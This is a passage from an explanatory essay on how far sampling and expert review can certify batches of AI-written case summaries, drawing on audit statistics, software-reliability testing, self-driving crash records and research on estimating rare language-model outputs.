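where t₁, t₂ and so on are the fractions by which the faulty entries are wrong, starting with the largest. The multipliers come from the Poisson distribution. In the $10 million account, a clean sample gives 3.00 × $166,667, or $500,000. One entry that is 10% wrong raises the limit to about $529,000, and the account fails.

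This happens because a plan with 60 selections passes the account only if the sample contains no errors. An auditor who expects a few small errors should choose a shorter interval at the start. With an interval of $150,000 and 67 selections, the same finding gives a limit of about $476,000, and the account passes.

The FRC allows an auditor to dismiss an error as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the error does not affect the rest of the account. If the supporting documents are missing and no other check is possible, the auditor must treat the entry as wrong. Both rules would suit AI output. A team that calls an invented date a one-off should have to show why the model could not have invented others, and a summary should count as faulty if its transcript is missing.

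### How other evidence reduces the sample

The figure of 60 assumes that the sample is the auditor's only evidence. Often there is more. A company may require a second person to approve large payments, for instance, or the auditor may compare its interest expense with its loans and interest rates. PCAOB describes how these combine in the *audit risk model*:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD.

AR is the overall risk that a material misstatement remains undetected. *Inherent risk*, IR, is the risk that a misstatement arises, and *control risk*, CR, is the risk that the company's controls fail to stop it. AP is the risk that comparisons like the one with interest rates also miss it. TD is the risk of incorrect acceptance that the auditor can then allow in the sample.

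Suppose the auditor wants an overall risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at its maximum of 1. If the controls fail half the time and the comparisons miss 30% of the misstatements that get past the controls, TD is 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. The $10 million account then needs only 22 selections. GAO simplifies the choice to three levels, requiring 95% assurance from the auditors' own tests when the risk of misstatement is high, 86% when it is moderate and 63% when it is low. For the $10 million account, those levels require 60, 40 and 20 selections, respectively.

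Auditors must test controls before relying on them, and weak controls require a larger sample. According to the GAO, the US Defense Department's earlier plan to get a clean audit opinion relied on its internal controls. The department's revised plan, which aims for a clean opinion by the end of 2028, relies on manual testing of large samples, with AI tools as needed.

For AI output, an organisation could estimate inherent risk by running the same model on similar files whose summaries experts have already graded. Controls could include a program that checks whether every name, date and quotation in a summary appears in the transcript, or a caseworker who reads the transcript before deciding. Comparison with last year's handwritten summaries could also suggest omissions, for example if 30% of those mentioned a medical condition but only 10% of the AI's do. None of this justifies a smaller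 sample until the organisation has measured how often each check fails, which it could do by planting known errors and counting how many get through. A check also provides evidence only about the faults it can detect, so a program that verifies dates will not detect that a summary leaves out a threat to someone's life.

Auditors can easily claim too large a reduction. The PCAOB defines AP as the risk of missing misstatements that have got past the controls. Suppose the controls miss half of all material misstatements and the comparisons miss 30%, all of which the controls also miss. The comparisons then miss 60% of the misstatements that get past the controls, so the account needs 36 selections. An auditor who stops at 22 has an overall risk of 10%, twice the intended level. The same danger arises when one language model checks another, because both may misread a passage for the same reason.

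### Stopping at any time, with AI choosing the draws

Monetary unit sampling normally fixes the number of selections in advance. Statisticians developed *risk-limiting audits* for a similar problem, checking vote counts by hand. These audits cap the chance of confirming a wrong result. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) points out that errors in accounts and elections are usually zero or small but can be large, which can make standard approximations very inaccurate.

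*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to accounts. The auditor draws entries one at a time, never the same one twice, and updates an interval for the share of the money that is misstated. The audit ends when the interval is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide. An ordinary 95% interval does not correct for checking the data repeatedly in this way.

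An auditor can use imaginary bets to calculate an interval for the misstated share. For each possible value of the share, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value, at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If the value is correct, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The auditor discards every value against which the gambler has reached $20, and the remaining values form the interval. The 5% limit covers the entire series of draws, so the auditor can stop at any point and for any reason.

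To simplify, suppose every entry in a very large account is either correct or completely false, and take the claim that 5% of the money is misstated. A gambler who stakes everything on each entry being correct multiplies the money by 1/0.95 each time and reaches $20 after 59 correct entries, the same number the zero-error plan requires, but loses everything on a single false entry. A gambler who stakes only half loses just half the money on a false entry, but needs 116 correct entries in a row to reach $20. Shekhar and colleagues choose the size of each bet based on the results so far.

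The auditor can also make some entries more likely to be selected than others. Without other information, Shekhar and colleagues draw entries in proportion to their recorded value. If an AI has predicted how wrong each entry is, the auditor can draw in proportion to the value multiplied by the prediction, which focuses the checks on likely errors. To prevent bias, an entry with three times its usual chance of selection counts a third as much. If the predictions are bad, the auditor has to check more entries, but the result is still valid as long as every entry that might be wrong has some chance of selection.

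This method requires a known limit on how far off the predictions can be, and the intervals become very wide unless that limit is tight. Shekhar and colleagues therefore offer a second method for predictions of unknown quality. The auditor draws entries by value and uses the predictions only to reduce random variation in the estimate. The procedure uses the checked entries to estimate how closely the predictions follow the truth, and gives useless predictions almost no weight.

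In their simulations, drawing entries by value needed far fewer checks than giving every entry an equal chance, especially when a few entries held most of the money. Predictions within 10% of the truth reduced the number further. The second method also saved many checks when predictions were good, but saved fewer as predictions got worse. These were small simulated accounts, some with only 200 entries, and the auditor's check always revealed the true amount. The guarantee covers only sampling risk. PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the largest audit firms, helped fund the research.

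### Visible and hidden stakes in AI output

Value-weighted sampling suits AI output when the amount at stake in each item is known beforehand. Suppose the 50,000 summaries in the invented batch support decisions on $500 million of payments. One hundred cases involve $2 million each, and the other 49,900 involve about $6,000 each. If the organisation can tolerate errors affecting $5 million, or 1% of the money, it needs 300 selections, one every $1.67 million. These include all 100 large cases, some of them selected twice, and about 180 small ones. Reviewing these 280 summaries costs $16,800. A plain random sample of 300 summaries would cost $18,000 and have a 55% chance of including none of the large cases.

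Contract values and drug doses could also serve as weights, with some care. One milligram of one drug can be more dangerous than 500 milligrams of another, so a hospital might weight each dose by its share of that drug's maximum safe dose.

The weights should also come from a source the AI did not write. If the AI describes a $10 million contract as a $10,000 one and the organisation samples by the AI's figures, the contract has little chance of being selected. Auditors have the same problem with understated amounts. GAO suggests looking for unpaid bills that a company left out of its accounts by sampling the payments the company made after the end of the year.

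GAO also recommends monetary unit sampling only if no item can be wrong by more than its recorded amount, which is harder to meet. That condition is reasonable for a $1,000 invoice, which at worst is worthless. But the disastrous summary in the invented batch would cause $50 million of harm, even though it may concern a payment of only $6,000. Value weighting would then give it a 0.36% chance of selection, compared with 0.6% in a plain random sample of 300. If all the selected summaries were clean, the organisation could correctly report that errors affected less than $5 million of payments and still be exposed to a $50 million loss from one unread summary.

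The organisation could instead weight each summary by the worst harm it could cause. Election auditors do something similar when they draw batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each could contain. Weighting works if experts can recognise the dangerous cases in advance, such as those involving a threat to someone's life. The organisation can then review all of those and sample the rest. If the experts cannot tell which cases are dangerous, they have to assign the same worst case of $50 million to every summary. The possible harm then adds up to $2.5 trillion, and 300 clean reviews would show only that the actual harm is below about $25 billion.

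## Why rare, severe errors escape a sample

Experts who cannot tell in advance which summaries are dangerous have to sample at random, and a random sample seldom includes a rare item. The hypothetical batch of 50,000 summaries contains 50 with a serious error, and a random sample of 299 misses all of them about 74% of the time. The batch also contains one summary with a disastrous error, which the sample has a 0.6% chance (299/50,000) of including.

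### Finding one summary in 50,000

To have a 95% chance of reading one particular summary, experts have to read 95% of the batch. The task gets easier if several summaries contain the error. Experts who read a share f of a large batch miss all D faulty summaries with a probability of about (1 − f)^D. Setting this to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/D).

| Faulty summaries in the batch | Share to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Cost |
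|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $2.85 million |
| 2 | 78% | $2.33 million |
| 5 | 45% | $1.35 million |
| 10 | 26% | $780,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | $174,000 |

Finding one faulty summary may be reason enough to reject a batch, but others may remain in it. If five summaries are faulty, experts have to read 99% of the batch for a 95% chance of finding them all. If the batch contains a single disastrous error, experts who notice only four in five such errors have an 80% chance of catching it, even after reading every summary.

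Repeating the sample every month is a slow way to find rare errors. If each month's batch contains one disastrous summary, experts who review 299 summaries a month would take 167 months on average, or almost 14 years, to find the first. There is a 5% chance that they would still have found none after 42 years, by which time about 500 disastrous summaries would have gone out.

### Why the average loss comes out too low

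The organisation might try to estimate its losses instead of its error rate. The experts would put a cost on each error in the sample, and the organisation would scale the total up to 50,000 summaries. The true figure is $51.1 million, of which the single disastrous summary accounts for about 98%. A sample of 299 typically contains 12 minor errors, so the possible estimates look like this:

| What the sample contains besides minor errors | Probability | Estimated loss for the batch |
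|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% | $100,000 |
| One serious error | 22% | $3.4 million |
| Two or more serious errors | 4% | $6.8 million or more |
| The disastrous error | 0.6% | More than $8 billion |

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the true loss. But an organisation that draws one sample will get an estimate that is far too low more than 99% of the time, and more than 160 times too high otherwise.

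The usual margin of error does not reflect the risk of a rare, severe error. For the most common kind of sample, with 12 minor errors and nothing worse, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly $45,000 to $156,000. The formula measures only how much costs vary within the sample, so if the sample misses the disastrous summary, the interval does not account for its cost. The organisation can validly conclude that fewer than 1% of its summaries are disastrous, but that would allow almost 500 of them.

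A larger sample doesn't help much unless it is enormous. With 5,000 reviews, costing $300,000, the organisation would probably find about five serious errors and estimate their total cost fairly well, but it would still have a 90% chance of missing the disastrous one. Sampling high-stakes items more heavily helps only if experts can judge the stakes beforehand, and random audits meant to deter careless work are suitable only if no single error would be catastrophic.

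### What safety engineers concluded about testing

Aviation engineers face the same arithmetic when they have to show that software almost never fails. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

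*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli at NASA, calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. On average, running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years, and running 10,000 copies side by side until one failed would take 114 years. A single failure would also be very weak evidence of the true rate, so a proper test would take even longer.

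Testing still takes too long when engineers repair the faults it reveals. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The common faults appear early, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, testing for almost twelve times as long raised the average time between failures less than fourfold.

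Butler and Finelli did find one case where testing works. A system that receives only one input a day goes through few inputs in ten hours, and if a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years instead of a million. But they warned that someone must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. AI summaries have this problem. If an expert needed 30 minutes to judge each answer, the 1.3 years would become almost 24,000 years of nonstop reading.

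Littlewood and Strigini asked what a perfect test record is worth. They started from complete ignorance about the failure rate and found that after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It must already have run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of lasting a billion more. On the same assumption, 299 clean reviews would give a 50% chance that the next 299 summaries are also clean, but only a 0.6% chance that all 49,701 unreviewed summaries are.

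Complete ignorance is a harsh assumption, and an organisation with experience of similar models may reasonably start with more confidence. But most of its final confidence then comes from that prior belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and they are willing to test it for a thousand hours. They can reach that conclusion only if they more or less believed it before the test.

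Evidence from outside the test can support such a belief, though usually less strongly than people hope:

- A developer may have a good record. If its last n systems all met the requirement, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of failure. It also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two programs are.
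- Engineers can test physical structures under more stress than they will meet in use. A bridge that holds 40 tons will normally hold 20. Software failures tend to come from unusual combinations of inputs rather than from too much of any one thing, so passing a hard test does not guarantee passing an easier one.
- Several teams can write separate versions of a program and let the versions vote. This improves reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently, because some inputs are hard for all of them.

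Voting can miss far more errors when models tend to fail on the same files than when they fail independently. Suppose two models each leave out a vital fact in one summary in 1,000. If their omissions were independent, both would omit it in one summary in a million. But suppose all the omissions occur in the hardest 1% of files, where each model fails 10% of the time, independently of the other. Each model's overall failure rate is still one in 1,000, but both fail together in one summary in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

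Two decades after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that its basic message still held. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to the *test oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. They also objected to the reading that their paper had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford. For AI summaries, the oracle is an expert whose review costs $60 per summary, so the limit is low. Showing with 95% confidence that a process makes fewer than one disastrous error per million summaries would take about 3 million reviews that find no such error, at a cost of $180 million.

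### What the driving record can establish

Self-driving cars are a well-known recent case. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, concluded that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. This would have taken the test fleets of the time decades or centuries. The shortest of these distances, as reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, is 275 million miles without a failure, which would show with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same distance when 3 is divided by that rate.

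This is a weak claim, since it shows only that the cars' rate is no higher than 1.09. Showing that cars with a true rate 20% lower are safer takes about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers at the benchmark rate would have about 55 fatal accidents and the cars about 44, a difference just large enough to rule out luck.

A decade later, Waymo has almost covered the shortest distance. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that the company's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal accidents over that distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of supporting RAND's weakest claim, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

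For less severe crashes, the evidence is already strong. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo's figures through March 2026 show 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. Luck could hardly explain such a gap. By September the reduction was 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

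The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, a limitation that analysts raised in Quartz (2026). Within those limits, the injury figures are also indirect evidence about deaths. A fatal crash often has the same causes as one that breaks a leg, so a car that avoids most serious crashes probably avoids many fatal ones. AI summaries offer much less of this indirect evidence, because a low rate of misspelled names is a poor guide to how often a model leaves out a death threat.

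### Errors that spread and errors that stay in one place

How hard an error is to find by sampling depends on how many places it affects. An error that changed most of a document would be visible in almost any paragraph. A wrong date or other false claim may affect only one line, so a partial check of a long document tends to miss it.

Random sampling works poorly on ordinary mathematical proofs, because a single false step can invalidate the whole proof. If a proof has 1,000 steps and one is false, someone who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. But according to the *PCP theorem*, which computer scientists proved in 1992, a computer can rewrite any formal proof as a *probabilistically checkable proof*, a longer text that a checker can test by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. A correct proof always passes. If no valid proof of the claim exists, any text submitted in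 this format fails at least half the time. Twenty independent tests reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a million.

The format works by spreading each error across many entries. Suppose a message consists of 100 numbers. The sender treats them as the heights of 100 points and finds the one polynomial curve of degree 99 or less that passes through them all. The sender then lists the curve's height at 10,000 points. Two different curves of this kind can meet at no more than 99 points, so changing even one number in the message changes at least 9,901 of the 10,000 entries. Comparing the original and changed lists at a single random entry would reveal the change at least 99% of the time.

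If a cheat alters one entry in the list, that entry no longer fits the curve, and anyone can recover the original message from the rest. Probabilistically checkable proofs combine codes of this type with random tests of whether the entries fit together and whether the encoded steps obey the rules of logic. The tests are likely to catch a cheat unless the changes are so small that a valid proof can still be recovered.

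Ordinary prose has no such encoding. An organisation could turn a summary into a polynomial and list 10,000 points, which would protect the text against copying errors. But a summary that leaves out a death threat can be encoded just as easily as one that includes it. Random tests could detect the omission only with a formal rule for what a good summary contains, which nobody has.

Some working documents are structured so that an error in one place can show up in another. In double-entry bookkeeping, each amount appears in two accounts, so an error in one of them upsets the balance. An organisation could similarly ask an AI to list the key facts twice, once by date and once by topic, and then compare the lists. This would catch some slips, but if the model misunderstood the interview, it would probably make the same mistake in both lists and they would agree.

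Sampling is also good at finding errors that recur across a batch. If a model misreads a new interview form and spoils 1,000 summaries, a sample of 299 has a 99.8% chance of including at least one of them. Finding a recurring error can sometimes prevent a disaster even when the sample misses the disastrous case itself. Suppose a model routinely leaves out threats made by relatives. In 999 cases the omission makes no difference to the decision, and in one it leads to a death. Reviewers who grade errors only by their consequences may pass over the harmless omissions as minor. If they also record what kind of mistake the model made, they have a good chance of discovering the pattern, though this does not help with an error that happens only once.

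### Estimating the tail without waiting for it

Researchers have tried to estimate how often language models produce very rare bad outputs without waiting for those outputs to appear. Their methods start from the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time. Asking a question many times shows how likely bad behaviour is, even if it is quite unlikely, while a single answer shows only whether the model behaved badly that time.

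In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used these probabilities to predict how a model would behave when it received far more questions than its developers could test. They took the ten questions most likely to produce a bad answer and examined how quickly the probabilities rose towards the top of the list. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that this rise should follow a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the probability that only one question in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) should shrink by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

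Suppose the most dangerous question in 100 produces a bad answer once in a million attempts, and the most dangerous in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, without their minus signs, are 13.8 and 9.2, so the second is two thirds of the first. A developer who had tested only 1,000 questions could apply the same factor again to predict 6.1 for the most dangerous question in 10,000, or one bad answer in about 460 attempts. Applying it once more gives 4.1 for the most dangerous in 100,000, or one in 60.

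Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

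The forecast depends on ten observations, so an unusual set of test questions can skew it. The method also assumes that future questions resemble the tested ones, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts would violate that assumption. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. They expected the method to extend to billions, but could not confirm this.

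A different approach, *importance sampling*, measures how likely a model is to give a bad answer to one particular question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled answers from a modified version of the model that behaves badly more often. To correct for the modification, they reduced the weight of each bad answer x to p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model writes x and q(x) is the probability that the modified model does. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers sampled.

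For example, suppose the original model gives a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts. A sample of 500 of its answers would have a 95% chance of containing no bad ones. If the modified model gives a bad answer once in five attempts, 500 answers will include about 100 bad ones. In the simplest case, the modification makes every bad answer 2,000 times as likely, so each one counts as 1/2,000 of a bad answer. The 100 bad answers then add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000, the original model's true rate.

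In practice, the weights differ from answer to answer because the modification raises the probability of some bad answers much more than others. If the original model behaves badly in a way that the modified one almost never does, most samples will miss that behaviour and give an estimate that is too low. The occasional sample that includes it will give one that is far too high, as happens with the sample that contains the disastrous summary.

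Angell and colleagues compared their importance-sampling estimates with estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers per question. The two agreed well, but importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. When one model answered each of 313 harmful requests once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Small changes in wording also had large effects, and rephrasing one request raised the probability of a harmful answer from one in 5,000 to 45%. If case files affect a summarising model in a similar way, a low risk on one file would be poor evidence of a low risk on a similar-looking file.

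Two papers from September 2026 took these ideas further. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. Once they had prepared the modified model, 128 answers per estimate were enough to come within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of runs for their rarest events on a small model. They chose events whose probabilities they could verify, such as whether certain words appear. These events are much simpler than an error of judgement in a legal memo, and both models were small.

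In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) developed a method for estimating the probability of rare outputs without access to a model's inner workings. It divides a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If one answer in ten exceeds 1,000 words, one in ten of those exceeds 3,000, and one in ten of those exceeds 10,000, then one answer in 1,000 exceeds 10,000 words. At each step, the method concentrates on prompts similar to those that produced the longest answers so far. With as few as 200 answers, Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of extremely long answers from commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their prompts were artificial, and they warned against reading the results as rates in actual use.

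Dividing the event into steps can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to estimate its probability. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, calculate that estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes about 10 million ordinary attempts, because the event has to occur about 100 times. With steps, about 100,000 attempts are enough. But this method requires a measure of how close each output comes to failure. Wang and colleagues trained a program to learn this measure from examples already labelled "failure" or "normal", and an organisation that has never seen a disastrous summary has no examples of failure to use.

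### The missing automatic test

All these methods need an easy way to recognise a bad output. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of a fixed sentence or keyword, and Eshra and colleagues counted words and repetitions. Angell and colleagues used an AI judge and acknowledged that it was a possible source of error.

Importance sampling and forecasting save no money when experts are the judges, because the organisation could have them read the entire batch for $3 million. Importance sampling with 500 answers would cost $30,000 for a single case file, or $1.5 billion for all 50,000. Forecasting from 900 files, with 100 summaries of each, would take 90,000 reviews and cost $5.4 million.

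If the organisation had a reliable automatic test for disastrous summaries, it could run the test on all 50,000 and would not need to estimate how many there were. But suppose the test is an AI judge that wrongly flags one sound summary in 1,000 as disastrous. It would flag about 50 summaries in the invented batch, of which at most one would be a real disaster. An estimate based on those flags would mostly count the judge's mistakes.

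The methods could still help with severe errors that someone can describe exactly. A program can check whether a summary gives the wrong country of origin or confuses two applicants, so the organisation could forecast how often a new model will make those mistakes. It can't forecast how often the model will omit a fact whose importance only a specialist would recognise.

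## What expert review costs and when partial review pays

A sample rarely catches the worst errors, so the organisation could read the whole batch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a review, the error rate, and the harm an unnoticed error does.

### Measured review times

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. In a subset of 220 tasks, an expert's assessment of a model's work took 109 minutes and cost $86 on average, while doing the task without AI took 404 minutes and cost $361. The reviewers were comparing two or more pieces of work on a task they had not graded before, so someone who checks similar documents every day would probably be faster. But the costs assume median wages, and experts this experienced would probably charge more.

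If the invented organisation's experts needed 109 minutes per review instead of 30, each review would cost $218 instead of $60. The 299 planned reviews would cost about $65,000 instead of $17,940, and reading the whole batch would cost $10.9 million.

Review time also limits how much work AI can save. GPT-5, one of the models tested, finished a task about 90 times faster than an expert. Patwardhan and colleagues then assumed that an expert reviews each draft and redoes the task unless the draft is better than a human expert's work, as 39% of GPT-5's drafts were. On average this takes

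4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. With the older GPT-4o, whose drafts were better only 12.5% of the time, the experts would have lost time. Since a review takes 27% as long as the task, at least 27% of drafts must be good enough before reviewing them saves any time.

It is harsh to assume that every rejected draft must be redone from scratch, because many need only small repairs. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore calculates the best case, in which no draft needs repair. The gain is then 404/(4.5 + 109), or 3.56 times. Newer models write better drafts, but even a perfect model that answered instantly could not raise the gain above 3.7 times unless reviews became faster.

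These figures leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to human work and rated about 3% as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud.

Figures for other kinds of work are less direct. For code, Lijo reanalysed data from METR, a research organisation that timed 16 experienced software developers. After a colleague reviewed their code, the developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes per task on fixes when they were allowed to use AI and 9.7 minutes when they were not. The difference could be due to chance, and these times cover fixing the code, not reviewing it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses recorded times for experts who did the 220 OpenAI tasks with AI help, but each time combines prompting, waiting, review and correction. For case summaries, the best guide is the roughly 72 minutes that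 Home Office caseworkers needed to get through an interview transcript without a summary, which would cost $144 at $120 an hour.

### When a sample reveals nothing about the rest

The statistician Alexander Mood proved in 1943 that, under certain conditions, an inspector can learn nothing about the errors in the rest of a batch from the errors in a sample. *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden* (Puntel, 1995) describes how the quality expert W. Edwards Deming used this theorem to argue against acceptance sampling.

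Suppose the AI writes a batch of 50,000 summaries, and each has a fixed 1% chance of containing a serious error, independently of the others. Experts who review 299 of them learn nothing about the errors in the other 49,701. They should expect about 497 errors in those whether they found no errors in the sample or ten.

In general, if the batch has N summaries, the sample has n, and the error rate is p, the probability of k errors in the sample and j in the rest is

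[(n choose k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)] × [(N−n choose j) p^j (1 − p)^(N−n−j)].

The first bracket does not contain j and the second does not contain k, so the two counts are independent. An organisation with such a process would accept some batches and reject others purely by luck, and as Puntel notes, the accepted batches would be no better than the rejected ones.

Mood's theorem applies when an organisation already knows the error rate, so a sample gives it no further information about the unread summaries. This is consistent with the earlier calculations, in which 299 clean reviews showed that the error rate was below 1%, because the organisation in those calculations did not know the rate. The sample gave it information about the rate, and therefore about the unread summaries.

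### Deming's all-or-none rule

If the organisation learns nothing about the other summaries from a sample, it faces the same choice for each one. Reviewing a summary costs k₁. Leaving it unread costs k₂ if it contains an error, so the average cost is p × k₂, where p is the probability of an error. The cheapest policy is therefore to review every summary if p is greater than k₁/k₂ and none if p is smaller.

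SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two of Deming's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit, and repairing a television with a faulty circuit cost $30, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of circuits were faulty. The actual rate was 0.015%, but the company tested every circuit, wasting almost $18 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate of one in 2,000, so the store was right to check them all.

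Both examples assume that someone finds the error later and fixes it. The television maker tested each finished set, so a faulty circuit cost it a repair. Nobody tests a case summary again after a decision relies on it, so k₂ has to include the harm the error causes. In the invented batch, where k₁ is $60, the rule gives these results.

| Worst error | Actual rate | Break-even rate | Average cost per unread summary |
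|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 4% | None, since a review costs more than the error | $2 |
| Serious | 0.1% | 0.3% | $20 |
| Disastrous | 0.002% | 0.00012% | $1,000 |

Minor and serious errors together cost an average of $22 per summary, too little to justify a $60 review. Disastrous errors add an average of $1,000 per summary, so the organisation should review every summary. This would cost $3 million, compared with an average loss of $51.1 million without review, and would pay for itself even if the experts caught only 6% of the harm.

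The decision therefore depends on the rate of disastrous errors, which is the hardest rate to estimate from a sample. To justify reviewing nothing, the organisation would have to show that this rate is below 0.00012%, or one in 833,000. By the rule of three, that would take about 2.5 million reviews with no disastrous errors found, at a cost of $150 million.

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below k₁/k₂, and so that review is unnecessary, takes about 3k₂/k₁ reviews that find no errors. At k₁ per review, this costs about 3k₂, or as much as three missed errors, whatever each review costs. For serious errors this is about $60,000, compared with $3 million for a full review. Because the test allows no errors, a batch with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass only 37% of the time, so the organisation might prefer a larger sample that allows a few. For disastrous errors, the test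 costs far more than reviewing the whole batch.

Partial review can pay if experts can recognise the dangerous cases in advance, because the organisation can then apply the rule to each group separately. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 cases involve a threat to someone's life, and these carry 99% of the risk of disaster. Reading their summaries costs $300,000, or $60 each. Leaving one of the other 45,000 summaries unread costs about $33 on average, including $11 for the remaining risk of disaster, so the organisation should not read them. The total cost is about $1.8 million, compared with $3 million for reading everything. This works only if the dangerous group contains nearly all the risk. If it contained only 90%, leaving each of the other summaries unread would cost about $133, and they would be worth reading too.

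### What a sample buys when the error rate varies

Deming's rule requires a known and stable error rate. Puntel objects that a company can estimate the rate only by inspecting a sample, usually a larger one than a quick check would use, and that it must repeat the estimate in case the rate changes. Deming and others preferred control charts, which track a process over time, but Puntel notes that these also rely on samples. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know the supplier's process is stable.

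Many processes are not stable. Papadakis (1985) examined several factory cases and found that full inspection saved money where Deming's rule called for it. Deming wanted to improve a process until full inspection could stop, but several of the factories did not manage this over a long period. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, explains that the designers of the classical sampling plans included restrictions to protect against outliers, such as an unusually bad batch.

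A sample can be worth a lot when quality varies. Suppose, ignoring disastrous errors, that 0.1% of summaries contain a serious error in nine months out of ten, and that a faulty update raises the rate to 2% in the tenth. The average rate is 0.29%, just under the break-even rate of 0.3%, so an organisation that knew only the average would read nothing. It would lose an average of $2.9 million a month, while reading everything would cost $3 million.

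Now suppose that experts read 299 summaries each month and read the rest of the batch if they find two or more serious errors. They leave the rest unread in 96% of normal months and less than 2% of bad months. The average cost of reviews and missed errors falls to about $1.3 million a month. The sample costs $17,940 and saves about $1.6 million, because it shows whether the month is normal or bad.

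This works because the two kinds of month differ by a factor of 20 and errors are common enough in the bad months to appear in the sample. When errors are very rare, a sample adds little. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, considers a supplier that delivers 1,000 parts a day and has had three faulty parts in a million. The next delivery has a 99.6% chance of containing no faulty parts, and inspecting 510 of the 1,000 raises that chance for the remaining parts only to 99.8%. Baudin argues that one faulty part from such a good supplier suggests that something has changed, so the buyer should inspect everything until it is confident that quality has recovered. Likewise, a single disastrous summary should lead reviewers to check every summary until they are confident in the quality again.

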